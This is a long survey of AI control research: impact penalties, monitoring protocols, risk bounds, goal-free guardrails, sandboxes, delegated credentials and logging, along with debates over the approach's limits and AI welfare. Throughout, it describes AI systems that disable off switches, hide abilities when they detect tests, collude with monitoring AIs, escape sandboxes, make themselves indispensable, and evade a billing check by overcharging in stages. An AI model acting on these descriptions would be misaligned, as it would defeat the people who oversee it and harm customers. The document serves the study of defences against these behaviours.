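Another reply is that the proof does not rule out a safeguard that blocks whatever it cannot show to be harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, "and allows it otherwise". The proof depends on both conditions, and such a safeguard does not meet the second because it may also block harmless actions.

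The crudest safeguard of this kind refuses every program, so it never lets a harmful one run, but it is useless. A better one might spend up to an hour looking for a proof that a program is harmless, let the program run if it finds one, and otherwise refuse. This safeguard always reaches a decision, and if its rules of proof are sound, it never lets a harmful program run. It allows a two-stage program from the argument above only if it can prove that T runs forever, so that the harmful stage never begins. It refuses the rest, including some harmless programs for which it failed to find a proof.

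Any safeguard that never permits harm must also refuse some harmless programs, because otherwise it would be the perfect checker that the theorem rules out. The theorem therefore limits how useful a completely safe system can be, but does not make safety impossible. Saltzer and Schroeder had already accepted this tradeoff in their rule of fail-safe defaults.

A safeguard that refuses any action not shown to be harmless suits some jobs better than others. A billing agent may need only a dozen kinds of action, and the company can refuse the rest without losing much. An AI that designs new medicines or runs a research programme will propose many useful actions that nobody can show to be harmless. If the safeguard refuses nearly all of them, the AI's owners will be tempted to loosen it, much as Bostrom feared that owners would disconnect a tripwire.

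The theorem also leaves out the difficulty of defining harm. Alfonseca and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that somebody could write such a definition in a programming language. A safeguard that refuses by default needs one too. "Nobody comes to harm" is not precise enough to check, unlike a rule such as "No customer pays more than the amount on the invoice". Proof that a system follows the invoice rule may be poor evidence that it harms nobody.

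Many control measures don't require anyone to predict what an AI will do. An operating system can stop any program after ten seconds, even if no one can tell whether it would ever have finished. Similarly, withholding a password from an agent blocks a payment that requires it.

Alfonseca and colleagues conceded that approximate answers are possible, with an error rate that can be made very small but never zero. They also observed that people run billions of programs on connected machines without any proof of safety and have so far been right to do so, but doubted that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. In an interview with Yuan (2021), Alfonseca extended the claim to AI of roughly human ability by asking whether it is possible to control a human being in all circumstances. It isn't, but banks don't need that much control over their cashiers, because they limit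 the cash in each drawer and count it at the end of the day. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise argued that people cannot "fully" control advanced AI. That may well be true, but partial control may still prevent most of the harm.

### Building the limit into the goal

Other researchers tried to make a box unnecessary by making the AI prefer to leave the world much as it was. Without such a preference, an AI rewarded for one result is usually indifferent to everything else. A robot that earns points only for assembling goods has no reason to avoid breaking the conveyor belt, and its designers cannot list every such side effect in advance.

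Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a penalty that needs no list. They noticed that damage tends to get in the way of many goals at once. Spilt paint, for instance, interferes with most things anyone might want to do on a factory floor. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will therefore probably also keep its ability to do what its designers really wanted. They called the method attainable utility preservation and defined it with two equations:

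PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

The symbols have these meanings:

- s is the current situation, a is the action under consideration, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing.
- R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for the task.
- Qᵢ(s, a) measures how well the agent could achieve an extra goal, number i, if it took action a now and pursued that goal from then on. The extra goals can be random.
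- Σᵢ means that the designer adds up the changes for all the extra goals. The vertical bars turn every change into a positive number, so gains in ability count as much as losses.
- SCALE(s) puts the penalty into sensible units. The designer can use the penalty of some mild action, or the total of the Q-values after doing nothing.
- λ (lambda) is the weight that the designer gives to the penalty.
- R_AUP(s, a) is the final score, which the agent tries to maximise over time.

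Suppose the billing agent has two ways to fix the double charge. It can rebuild the whole customer database, for a reward of 5, or edit one function, for a reward of 4. The designer has chosen two extra goals, and if the agent does nothing, its Q-values for them are 6 and 5. Rebuilding the database would lower these to 2 and 3, so the penalty is 4 + 2 = 6. Editing the function would lower them only to 5.7 and 4.8, so the penalty is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. If λ is 1, and the designer scales by a mild action whose penalty is also 1, the scores are:

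| Action | Reward | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the database | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Edit one function | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the penalty, the agent edits the function instead of rebuilding the database, but only if the penalty's weight, λ, is between about 0.18 and 8. Below that range, the agent still rebuilds the database, and above it, the agent does nothing. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

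The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that avoids shutdown can achieve more than one that is off. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from disabling its off switch. Turner and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, in which an agent moves from square to square towards a target. An ordinary agent pushed a crate irreversibly into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its off switch. The full version of the new method avoided all three and also passed two tests for perverse incentives. In one test, agents with a different baseline rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward and put the vase back to be smashed, because their penalty compared the world with one in which they had never acted. The new method avoided this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that step.

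The agent that passed all five tests had a perfect model of its small environment and could plan several steps ahead. A simpler version that learned by trial and error still disabled the off switch, because the comparison covered only one step and the effect of disabling the switch came later.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used a much larger simulated world, with billions of possible states, where patterns of cells grow and die by themselves. They used a single extra goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. In the hardest of four tasks, the agent earned 11 per cent more reward than an otherwise similar agent without the penalty and caused 61 per cent fewer side effects. In another task, it reduced side effects by only about a quarter. When the researchers set λ too high, the agent stopped moving. These are good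 results for a method that contains no description of what to protect, but the simulated world is far simpler than a real setting such as a company's accounts.

Unlike an access limit, an impact penalty can distinguish a careful correction to the billing code from a ruinous edit, even one that nobody anticipated.

An impact penalty limits an agent's effects only if the agent pursues the penalised score. The planning agents in the grid worlds did, because their program calculated the score and chose the plan that scored best. A large language model has no code that does this. Its developers can include the penalty in the training reward, but the trained model may still pursue something else, perhaps while behaving cautiously whenever it expects a check. Alignment research has to answer whether training has instilled the intended goal, so the penalty cannot serve as insurance against a failure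 of alignment. Withholding the password needed to make a payment can, because it prevents the model from making the payment whatever goal it has learned.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli point out that their penalty shapes only what the agent learns, and that the agent can still make damaging mistakes while learning, so it also needs outside limits that keep it away from anything valuable during training. A developer could instead calculate the penalty outside the model and block any action that scores too high. The penalty would then be a control measure, and the developer would not need to instil the goal in the model, but would need trustworthy estimates of how each action affects a real business.

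## Control as a safeguard against misalignment, 2023 to 2025

Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers have no reliable way to assess how misaligned a model is, which makes measures that work whatever goal a model has learned useful. A billing agent that behaves well in a thousand tests may be aligned, or it may have learned to recognise tests.

From 2023, some researchers set aside the question of whether a model is aligned and asked what it could do in a particular deployment if it were misaligned. The second question is easier because the answer depends on passwords, network connections and reviewers, which engineers can inspect. The answer can differ between deployments of the same model. For example, a misaligned billing agent can waste some computing time in a sandbox with invented customers, but it can take real customers' money if it has credentials for the payment processor.

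Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues set out this approach in a paper posted in December 2023 and published in 2024. Casper and Mindermann cite the paper for research on monitoring that stays reliable when the monitored system tries to evade it. They place 2025 work by Tomek Korbak and colleagues in the same line of research, in which people and weaker, relatively trusted AI systems together monitor a stronger, untrusted system.

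John Wentworth, a critic of the programme, quotes its aim in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), which is that developers should make sure their safety measures "prevent unacceptably bad outcomes" even if the models are misaligned and try to subvert the measures. This standard concerns outcomes, so a model that tries to steal money and fails still counts as controlled. Proponents thought developers could meet this standard for the first highly useful AI systems without a fundamental research breakthrough.

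### Google DeepMind's two lines of defence

Google DeepMind's 2025 plan deals with both questions. Its first line of defence is training, which becomes difficult once a model knows more than its supervisors. Most people could not say, for example, whether a move by AlphaGo, the company's Go-playing program, was a good one. As one remedy, Shah and colleagues propose having two copies of a model point out to a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. The developers train the model on the judge's verdicts, then look for unusual situations in which it still behaves badly and train it on those too.

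Shah and colleagues expected some failures to remain after training. Since a model may have learned to hide bad behaviour from the judge, they recommended that developers check it with techniques not used in training. The same applies to monitors, because a monitor that shares the judge's blind spots will miss the failures that training left behind.

The second line of defence treats the model as an untrusted insider. The company gives the AI its own network identity and permissions, so that the logs distinguish its actions from those of the engineer it works for. Software looks for patterns that resemble an attack. A coding agent might be allowed to read the whole internet but write to only a few approved sites, a restriction that would make most human programmers' work impossible. Shah and colleagues also expected that AI systems would eventually escape from ordinary sandboxes, because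 these depend on so much trusted software. They suggested disconnecting the model from the network and letting people use it only through a narrow interface. This setup would rely on so little trusted code that mathematicians could prove it correct, which is also why Anderson wanted a small checkpoint in 1972.

When a monitor raises an alarm, the company can shut the system down, investigate, or replace the suspicious action with a safer one. Shah and colleagues would usually investigate first, because a shutdown is expensive and monitors are often wrong. Blocking an action can also be unsafe. If a self-driving car is heading for a wall, for example, something else has to steer it. An agent that intends to misbehave later also has a reason to make itself indispensable, so that people are afraid to stop it. Shah and colleagues suggest regular drills in which a backup system takes over.

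The comparison with human insiders has limits. Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*, notes that agents might act far faster and on a larger scale than any one employee. Companies also base an employee's permissions on a role, such as receptionist or systems administrator. Four Flynn, Google DeepMind's vice president of security and privacy, told Kahn that this approach fails when one agent does the work of many roles and nobody is sure whom it is acting for.

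Developers can plan for a misaligned agent without believing that they have one. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), Google DeepMind assumes misalignment "for security-planning purposes". Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, compare the arrangement to a driving instructor who trusts the student but has a second set of brakes. By then, they had used a monitor to review a million coding tasks. Most of the flagged events came from agents that had misread a request or been too eager to finish it, with no sign of adversarial intent. This result is reassuring about the agents of 2026, although it excludes any events that the monitor missed.

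### From a named harm to a remaining risk

The first step in a control protocol is to name a specific harm, because "the agent does something bad" is too vague to block. Shah and colleagues narrow the task by trying to prevent only severe harm, which is easier to define than good behaviour in general, though they still call it challenging. The billing company might name a much smaller harm, such as customers losing more than $100,000 in total before anyone notices.

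The engineers then assume that the agent is trying to cause this harm, which changes which safeguards seem adequate. The rule that refuses any monthly run whose total differs from the previous month's by more than 5 per cent would catch most accidental bugs, because they tend to appear all at once. But if the company bills $1 million a month, an agent trying to overcharge customers could add $50,000 in the first month and $102,500 in the second, because the rule would compare the second month with a total that was already too high. The named harm would occur in two months without triggering an alarm. Comparing each run with the prices in customers' contracts would catch the overcharges.

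Next, the engineers list every effect that the agent's position allows. Its position includes its permissions, the files it can read, the programs that run its code and the people who read its notes. What the agent normally does is a poor guide, since an agent that has never opened the payroll system may still be able to. For each effect, the engineers choose a restriction or a check and write down what it costs. The list for the billing agent might look like this:

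| What the agent could do | Restriction or check | Cost | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order payments itself | It has no credentials for the payment processor | An engineer has to issue refunds | Somebody leaves a key where the agent can read it |
| Write code that overcharges customers | An engineer from another team reads the change, and a program compares each bill with the contract | About a day's delay | The contract records contain an error |
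| Send out card numbers | It works on invented customers with no internet connection | Some faults never appear in testing | An old test file contains real data |
| Talk an engineer into a bad release | The reviewer reads the code before the agent's note | A slower review | The reviewer misses a subtle flaw |

A restriction that works prevents an effect entirely, while a check allows the effect if the checker approves. It makes sense to restrict whatever the agent doesn't need and use checks for the rest.

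The engineers also have to count the usefulness lost to monitoring. Suppose that the agent saves the company 40 hours of work a week by taking 2,000 actions. If a monitor flags 1 per cent of those actions and each alarm takes a quarter of an hour to investigate, the investigations take 5 hours. A stricter setting that flags 10 per cent would require 50 hours, and the company would do better without the agent. Shah and colleagues recommend measuring such tradeoffs in conditions as close as possible to real use. They also want researchers to reduce what companies give up by choosing safe designs, so that companies have less reason to choose unsafe ones.

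### How much risk remains

The last step is to state the risk that the measures leave. For harm that a misaligned model causes, it is the product of two probabilities:

P(harm) = P(misaligned) × P(harm given misaligned and controlled)

P(misaligned) is the chance that the model is misaligned. The other factor, which might be called the control failure rate, is the chance that a misaligned model would cause the named harm despite the control measures. Both need a stated period, such as a year of use. Harm from mistakes and misuse needs separate estimates.

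If the company puts the chance of misalignment at 10 per cent and the control failure rate at 2 per cent, the risk is 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002, or 0.2 per cent.

The 10 per cent is little more than a guess, since nobody can measure misalignment reliably. The company can avoid relying on it by assuming the model is misaligned, which sets P(misaligned) to 1. The risk is then 2 per cent, ten times the estimate that used the 10 per cent figure. If the control failure rate is right, this is an upper bound on the true risk, however badly the training went.

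Unlike the earlier calculation for layers of safeguards, this one does not assume that failures are independent, because the control failure rate already describes what happens when training has failed. But careless measurement can reintroduce the assumption. If the company measures how often a cooperative agent's mistakes get past the reviewer, the result may not apply to a misaligned agent, which might choose errors that this reviewer tends to miss and could succeed much more often.

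A testing team has a model deliberately try to cause a harmless stand-in for the harm, and counts how often it succeeds. If 150 independent attempts all fail, the team can be about 95 per cent confident that the success rate for such attempts is below 2 per cent, because a rate of 2 per cent would produce 150 failures in a row only about 5 per cent of the time. This estimate does not cover kinds of attempt that the team did not think of. Anderson had the same doubt about his tiger teams, and there is more reason for it when a model may be cleverer than its testers.

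The risk also grows with the number of deployments. If fifty companies use the same misaligned model, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of suffering the harm, the chance that at least one of them does is about 64 per cent. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that the model is misaligned, the overall chance falls to about 6 per cent. A bound that one company finds acceptable may therefore protect a whole industry poorly, so the industry also needs its models to be aligned.

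### Why the control failure rate rises with capability

The 2 per cent rate applies to one model in one position, and a more capable model in the same position will usually have a higher rate. A weak model may lack the skill to cause the harm even without restrictions. In early 2025 Shah and colleagues thought developers could still argue that their models were unable to cause severe harm, but warned that this argument might soon stop working. Once it does, safety depends on the control measures.

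Checks become less reliable as models become more capable. An engineer reviewing four hundred lines of code will probably spot a deliberate flaw if the author is a weaker programmer, but may miss it if the author is much better. A capable model also works faster and produces more than people can read. Its owners are likely to trust it with longer jobs and wider access, which would let it do more harm.

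Test results are becoming less trustworthy. Casper and Mindermann report that models can now often detect when someone is testing them. A misaligned model that recognises a test might hide its abilities, which would make the measured control failure rate too low.

If the true rate rises from 2 to 20 per cent, the bound also rises to 20 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance of misalignment, the risk then rises from 0.2 to 2 per cent. To get back to 0.2 per cent by training alone, the developer would have to cut the chance of misalignment to 1 per cent, and would have no reliable way of knowing whether it had.

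Shah and colleagues expect better AI to greatly improve monitoring as well, because an AI monitor can read everything and still use something like human judgement. The control failure rate therefore depends less on a model's absolute ability than on the gap in ability between the model and whatever monitors it. A developer widens that gap by introducing a much stronger agent while keeping last year's monitor.

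A reviewer's approval becomes less useful once the reviewer no longer understands the agent's work, but withholding a credential still works until the agent can obtain one elsewhere or break into the system that requires it. Hacking skill is therefore the main ability to monitor in a sandboxed agent, while persuasion and subtle programming matter more when people approve the agent's work.

Shah and colleagues assume that AI progress will be roughly continuous, meaning that a modest increase in computing power and research won't suddenly produce a vastly more capable system. Developers could then test their defences on each new model and strengthen them before the next. The plan therefore doesn't need to withstand arbitrarily capable AI, but it depends on testing keeping pace with progress and could fail if capabilities jumped sharply between two tests.

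### A guardrail that estimates harm

One way to check a model that is cleverer than its reviewers is to use another AI, but that AI might be misaligned too. It might even collude with the model by not reporting the model's bad actions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a guardrail with no goals of its own. Like the billing shield, a guardrail checks an AI's outputs before they can affect the real world.

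The proposed guardrail is a "Scientist AI", which explains observations and estimates probabilities but does not act. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI lists the plausible interpretations of a safety rule and estimates the probability that the action would violate at least one of them. If the probability is above a set threshold, the guardrail rejects the action.

Suppose the rule is "No customer pays more than they owe", and the threshold for the chance of a violation is 1 per cent. The billing agent proposes to charge all customers their old price on the first of the month, then refund the difference a week later to those who have moved to a cheaper plan. The chance of a violation might be only 0.4 per cent if "owe" refers to the balance at the end of the month, but a violation is almost certain if it refers to the balance on each day. Both readings are plausible, so the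 guardrail rejects the proposal. An agent trying to get its proposal accepted would have an incentive to choose the first reading, but the guardrail does not leave that choice to the agent.

The estimates can be wrong, especially in situations unlike those in the training data. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have the guardrail calculate a range for each probability and apply a stricter threshold when the range is wide. An estimate of 0.6 per cent might pass if the true figure is almost certainly below 0.8 per cent, but not if it could easily be 3 per cent. They would also have the guardrail reject any request that rests on a contradictory or extremely improbable premise, because probabilities calculated from such premises can take almost any value.

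This approach resembles the safeguard from the incomputability debate that blocks any action it cannot prove harmless. Because it requires a low probability of harm instead of a proof, it can allow many more useful actions, but it will also sometimes allow a harmful one, and these risks add up over many actions. If the billing agent takes 2,000 actions a week, each with an independent 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm, every action passes a 1 per cent threshold, yet the chance of at least one harmful action in the week is about 86 per cent. An agent that acts this often needs a far lower threshold, or a guardrail that assesses whole plans instead of single steps.

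The proposal also depends on the guardrail having no goals. Bengio and colleagues would train it on fixed data, without rewards for affecting the world, and give it no memory from one question to the next. They would ask it to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer, so that it could not gain by choosing answers that influence events. They also argue that training would favour explanations without hidden aims, because each extra bit needed to describe a theory halves its initial probability. A hidden aim that took ten bits to describe would make a theory initially 1,024 times less probable. They admit that the threat of hidden aims needs more research.

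In 2025 the full Scientist AI was a research plan. As a stopgap, Bengio and colleagues suggested adapting existing language models to estimate risks and explain their estimates, though such models imitate people and may have picked up human-like goals. They did not promise that even the full version would make a powerful agent completely safe, particularly one that hides its goals. Casper and Mindermann were more hopeful that some versions could be guaranteed to detect unsafe actions within known error bounds. The guardrail moves part of the alignment problem from the agent to the predictor that checks it. This helps if a trustworthy predictor is easier to build than a trustworthy agent, which is plausible because the predictor has a much narrower job.

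### Systems far abler than their overseers

Critics doubt that control measures would restrain a system far more capable than the people and programs monitoring it, and supporters largely agree. Shah and colleagues write that arguments based on control will "likely prove insufficient for highly capable AI systems". They hope that developers will eventually be able to examine a model's internal workings, or prove things about them, but say that this needs substantial further research. Casper and Mindermann add that methods for overseeing stronger systems with weaker ones might not extend to superhuman AI, and that nobody has verified the alignment of the AI systems now used as overseers.

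Control targets early systems of roughly human ability, but Wentworth argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* that most of the danger comes from the superintelligence that follows. The early systems matter mainly because developers hope to use them to work out how to align their successors. If several generations of AI precede superintelligence, each has to solve alignment well enough for the next one to continue the work. Keeping the first generation from stealing or escaping doesn't achieve that.

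Buck Shlegeris, one of the main advocates of control, replied under the essay that control "isn't a complete game plan and doesn't claim to be". Shlegeris thought it would probably also reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models, but conceded that the term is vague. Preventing early misaligned systems from escaping or sabotaging research on their successors would be valuable even if the same measures later failed.

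Katja Grace made a similar point about Bostrom's methods in 2014. But the extra time helps only if people use it well. If developers respond to a successful control protocol by immediately building a much stronger model, they use up the margin it gave them.

### False reassurance and lost effort

A working control protocol may also make developers feel safer than they are. In the path to disaster that Wentworth considers most likely, a company asks an early AI how to align a superintelligence, and the AI produces "slop", work that looks good at first glance but is wrong. The company's researchers don't understand the problem well enough to find the error, and they can't test the answer safely because the real test would be to build the superintelligence. They conclude that they have solved the problem and go ahead. The early AI in this scenario is not scheming, meaning secretly working against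 its developers, and a monitor that correctly reported this would only add to their confidence.

How much control can reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI depends on how much of that risk comes from scheming by early systems. Suppose the total risk is 30 per cent. Perfect control would lower it to 27 per cent if early scheming accounts for 3 percentage points, and to 10 per cent if it accounts for 20. Wentworth notes that many researchers put the risk of catastrophe between 2 and 20 per cent because that is how likely they think an early AI is to scheme successfully. Wentworth finds this range sensible for scheming but thinks most of the total risk comes from other sources.

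Shlegeris accepted that these limitations were real, but was not persuaded that control should get less than, say, 20 per cent of AI safety research effort. Shlegeris also counts getting useful research out of a scheming AI as part of control, which covers slop the AI produces deliberately but not slop it produces unintentionally. About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that neither of them had really argued the central point. Wentworth expects scheming by early systems to be unlikely or fairly easy to fix, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

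Other readers worried that techniques for getting useful research out of untrustworthy AI would speed up work on superintelligence as much as work on safety. One reply was that this objection applies to almost anything that gives developers more options, though its author admitted that this does not make the objection wrong. Casper and Mindermann have a related concern about "safetywashing", in which people justify research in the name of safety when it has no net safety benefit. Their example, which is close to control, is that better ways to oversee highly intelligent systems could help companies build systems that no human can reliably monitor.

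Control measures can also catch unintended errors, contrary to Wentworth's claim that they deal only with deliberate deception. The monitor at Google DeepMind mostly caught misunderstandings and overeagerness, and its developers used what they learned to build a live monitor that can respond when an agent unintentionally deletes data. But control measures offer little protection against honest mistakes in research whose results nobody can check, because a wrong theory of alignment is harder to recognise than a deleted database. Wentworth's criticism would apply to a developer that treated these measures as a substitute for understanding the research.

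False reassurance is also a danger when companies report risk. A reported risk of 0.2 per cent depends on a guess about alignment, whereas the 2 per cent bound depends only on the company's tests. If the company published both figures, confidence in one line of defence would be less likely to hide weaknesses in the other. The company would also need to state in its plan the control failure rate at which it would stop using the model. Otherwise it may accept a higher rate each time a more capable model arrives.

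### Systems with interests of their own

Another objection is that control measures might wrong AI systems if some of them are moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. Employers may not lock their staff in a room, read everything they write and replace them if they object, and similar treatment of such systems might also be wrong. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) lists confining them to environments chosen by people, and keeping them under surveillance, among the practices whose permissibility is open to question. In *AI Welfare Risks* (2025), Adrià Moret argues that near-future AI systems may have welfare and that restricting their behaviour could harm them, which creates a partial tension between AI welfare and safety.

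Nobody knows whether any current AI system is conscious, but some philosophers think consciousness may not be necessary for moral status. In the talk *Control, Cooperation and AI Welfare*, a speaker from Eleos AI, an AI welfare research organisation, bases a case for moral status on "robust agency", which means having preferences, desires and goals that are complex, general and reflective. On that view, the objection to control may become stronger as companies build more capable agents, which are also the ones that most need to be controlled.

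Another problem is that many safety tests rely on deceiving the model about its situation, as *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) points out. Tests of control measures often have to do this, because a model that knows, for example, that a payment system is fake may behave differently.

Replacing control with better training would not avoid the problem. In *AI alignment vs AI ethical treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2024) argue that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, it will be extremely challenging to avoid both mistreating them and leaving them unaligned. Training changes a system's desires to suit its developers, which might be a greater intrusion than denying it a password. Not creating such systems would be safest for both sides, but Bradley and Saad doubt that this is realistic.

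Several replies hold that the conflict is smaller than it looks. *Understand, align, cooperate* accepts that tensions exist but argues that many of the best ways to protect AI systems also protect people. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* gives a practical reason to expect some overlap. If models have states that resemble good or bad welfare, those states will affect their behavior, so developers have a reason to study them whether or not anyone settles the moral question. In an interview quoted in *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact*, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that an AI takeover could be even worse for the welfare of AI systems than human control. A misaligned system that seized power might not care about other AI systems.

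These replies do not show that every control measure is harmless. A billing agent seems unlikely to suffer from having no access to the payroll system, but deceiving it, watching it constantly or deleting it would be more serious if it had interests. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) concludes that moral consideration is compatible with oversight, interruption and correction, and that a system's strong refusal to be deleted does not prove that it has welfare. It recommends that researchers prefer reversible changes and keep deletions to a minimum. A company could follow this advice cheaply by pausing a suspect agent and storing a copy instead of erasing it. The copy would also help engineers find out what went wrong.

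## Limits placed on deployed agents, 2025 and 2026

Companies that deployed agents in 2025 and 2026 guarded mainly against blunders and hijacking by outsiders. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why the company's coding agent might do something dangerous: it may be overeager and go beyond what the user wanted, it may misjudge what an action will affect, it may read instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page (prompt injection), or the model may be misaligned. Anthropic said it did not currently see such misalignment in practice, and it tuned its defences to overeagerness and honest mistakes.

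These defences can also restrain a misaligned model, provided that the model cannot remove them.

### Principles and government frameworks

The Singapore Consensus has a companion report on agents, published in July 2026, for which Casper and Mindermann and their co-authors compared developers' documents with government guidance. They arrived at ten principles, six of which restrict or check a running agent:

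| Principle | What it requires | Government texts that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | An agent has only the access its current task needs | Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI; recommendations from China's industry ministry, which rule out administrator privileges for agents |
| Traceable identity | Others can tell which agent acted, for whom and with what permission | Singapore's framework; Article 13 of the EU AI Act; a paper from the US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence |
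| Auditability | Investigators can reconstruct what an agent did | Article 12 of the AI Act; China's AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0; the OECD AI Principles |
| Runtime assurance | An agent in use still behaves as it did when the company approved it | Singapore's framework; Article 15 of the AI Act |
| Interruptibility | People can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's work | Article 14 of the AI Act; China's framework, which calls for "one-click control" |
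| Human oversight | People make the decisions at set points | Singapore's framework; Article 14 of the AI Act |

The other principles concern testing before release, resistance to attack, interacting agents, and explanations that people can follow. For these, the companion report also draws on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and May 2026 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies.

Few of these texts bind a company that runs an ordinary agent. The AI Act's articles on these subjects formally cover only systems the law classes as high-risk, and Casper and Mindermann found no enforceable rule requiring least privilege for agents. They treated a practice as converging when several organisations had adopted or recommended it independently, which shows that experts agree but not that the practice prevents harm. They found the most agreement on limits that developers build in at the design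 stage, and the most usable tools for principles that came from older security engineering.

### Permissions that follow the task

Least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder described in 1975, is one of the most widely supported principles. An administrator usually sets a clerk's permissions once and changes them when the clerk changes jobs. Google argues that an agent's permissions should instead change with the task and with what its user currently wants. The billing agent could edit the billing code while fixing the double charge, then lose that access when an engineer asked it to summarise customers' complaints.

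OpenAI's guidance makes some actions unavailable to agents and requires a person to explicitly authorise certain others. OWASP, a software security non-profit, recommends checking before each tool call that the agent is allowed to use that tool, and capping how often it can call tools. Limiting an agent to ten refunds an hour, for example, does not prevent the first bad refund, but it gives people time to notice the problem before the agent issues many more.

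These limits depend on whoever installs the agent. OpenClaw, an agent that spread very quickly in early 2026, can run directly on its user's computer with the user's permissions. An attacker who takes over such an agent controls the whole machine. Huawei Cloud, one of the companies whose advice Casper and Mindermann collected, tells customers to isolate OpenClaw on its own network and "not to grant permissions with a single click to save time". Because OpenClaw is open source, its developers cannot make anyone follow such advice.

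### How a sandbox limits an agent

In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the design of the sandboxes in which it runs agents. Both the model and its harness, a program called Inspect, run outside the sandbox. Inspect sends in the commands that the model requests, so everything that happens inside begins with a step that Inspect allowed.

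UK AISI classifies isolation along three axes. One is tool isolation, which determines which tools the model can call and whether it can run code. An agent that only summarises complaints does not need to run code, and withholding that ability prevents many possible harms.

Host isolation keeps the agent from taking over the machine running the sandbox. The toolkit offers containers, which are quick to set up, and virtual machines for high-risk tests. Containers share the host's operating system kernel, so a flaw in the kernel may let the agent escape. A virtual machine runs its own operating system, and an agent that breaks it must still get past another barrier to reach the host.

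Network isolation controls which outside systems the agent can reach, including the internet. If the billing agent can read every file on a machine but has no network connection, it cannot send out a customer list unless it can also change the file that holds the network settings. For this reason, Anthropic argues that limits on files and limits on the network are each inadequate alone. By default, OpenAI's Codex agents have no network access and can edit files only in the folder they are working on.

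When UK AISI released the toolkit, it worried mainly that agents would damage infrastructure by accident. It also expected that a future agent might attack Inspect from inside the sandbox, since Inspect has to read whatever the sandbox sends back. A successful attack would violate Anderson's requirement that nobody can tamper with the checkpoint. In 2026, after an incident in its own testing, the institute tightened its agents' internet access and began to monitor tests in real time, according to its report *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

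Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new ability, and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Users who find this tiresome may turn the sandbox off.

### Delegated credentials

An agent that logs in with an engineer's password can do everything the engineer can. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, therefore wants agents to carry a credential showing that they act "on behalf of" a user, rather than acting as if they were that user. Other systems could then identify the agent and check what its user allowed.

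For the billing agent this might work as follows:

1. An engineer logs in and gives the agent its task.
2. The company's identity service issues a credential to the agent. It names the agent and the engineer, permits reading the billing code and querying the test database, and expires at five o'clock.
3. The agent presents the credential with each request.
4. The test database checks the name, the permission and the time, then answers. The live database finds no permission for itself in the credential and refuses.

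The key that the PocketOS agent found had none of these limits. Google Cloud adds another limit by tying each agent's credential to the computing environment where the agent runs, so that a thief cannot use the credential anywhere else.

Agents that start other agents complicate the scheme. An agent may create a dozen helpers that each exist for a few minutes, too briefly for anyone to register them, so they need credentials that expire just as quickly. Each helper should also receive only the permissions its part of the job requires. Otherwise, agents could accumulate permissions through the chain. An agent may also keep working after its user has logged out. Casper and Mindermann ask companies to decide in advance whether the credential then expires, passes to somebody else or needs a new authorisation.

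Large cloud companies already sell identity services for agents, and researchers have shown how to extend OAuth 2.0, the standard behind buttons such as "Log in with Google", to cover delegation to agents. Parts of this work are still drafts. An agent's identity is harder to establish outside the company that uses it, where a website has to decide whether to trust a visitor it has never dealt with. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests cryptographically so that sites can verify where they came from.

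### Records and changes over time

Logs record what agents do with the access their credentials give them. Google's guidance for its own agents is to record inputs, tool calls and their settings, outputs and, where feasible, intermediate reasoning. Such a log may contain card numbers or passwords, so it needs protection too. OpenAI recommends giving users a ledger of an agent's actions, which they can check afterwards without approving every step. This suits reversible actions, because users find mistakes such as an overcharge only after they have happened.

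The agent must not be able to change the record unnoticed. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework would link every action to a cryptographic chain of evidence. In a simple version, the logging program stores a short code with each entry, calculated from that entry and the code before it. If someone edits the entry for 3 March, its code no longer matches, and neither does any code after it. An intruder who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate all the codes, so the company must also keep a recent code somewhere the intruder cannot reach. Together, these measures fix the weakness of the billing agent's editable log. Auditability is one of the more settled principles because regulators in several countries already expect automatic records. Following a chain of actions across several companies' agents remains difficult.

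Runtime assurance is newer because it addresses a problem older software seldom had. An agent with long-term memory may stop behaving as it did in testing. If the billing agent notes that "refunds under $50 need no approval", when an engineer meant only one customer's refund, the error may affect its work for months. Casper and Mindermann recommend checking information before it enters long-term memory and saving versions of the memory that can be restored. Tencent Cloud gives each session its own virtual machine and clears the memory when the session ends. IBM proposes separate agents that watch for changes in behaviour.

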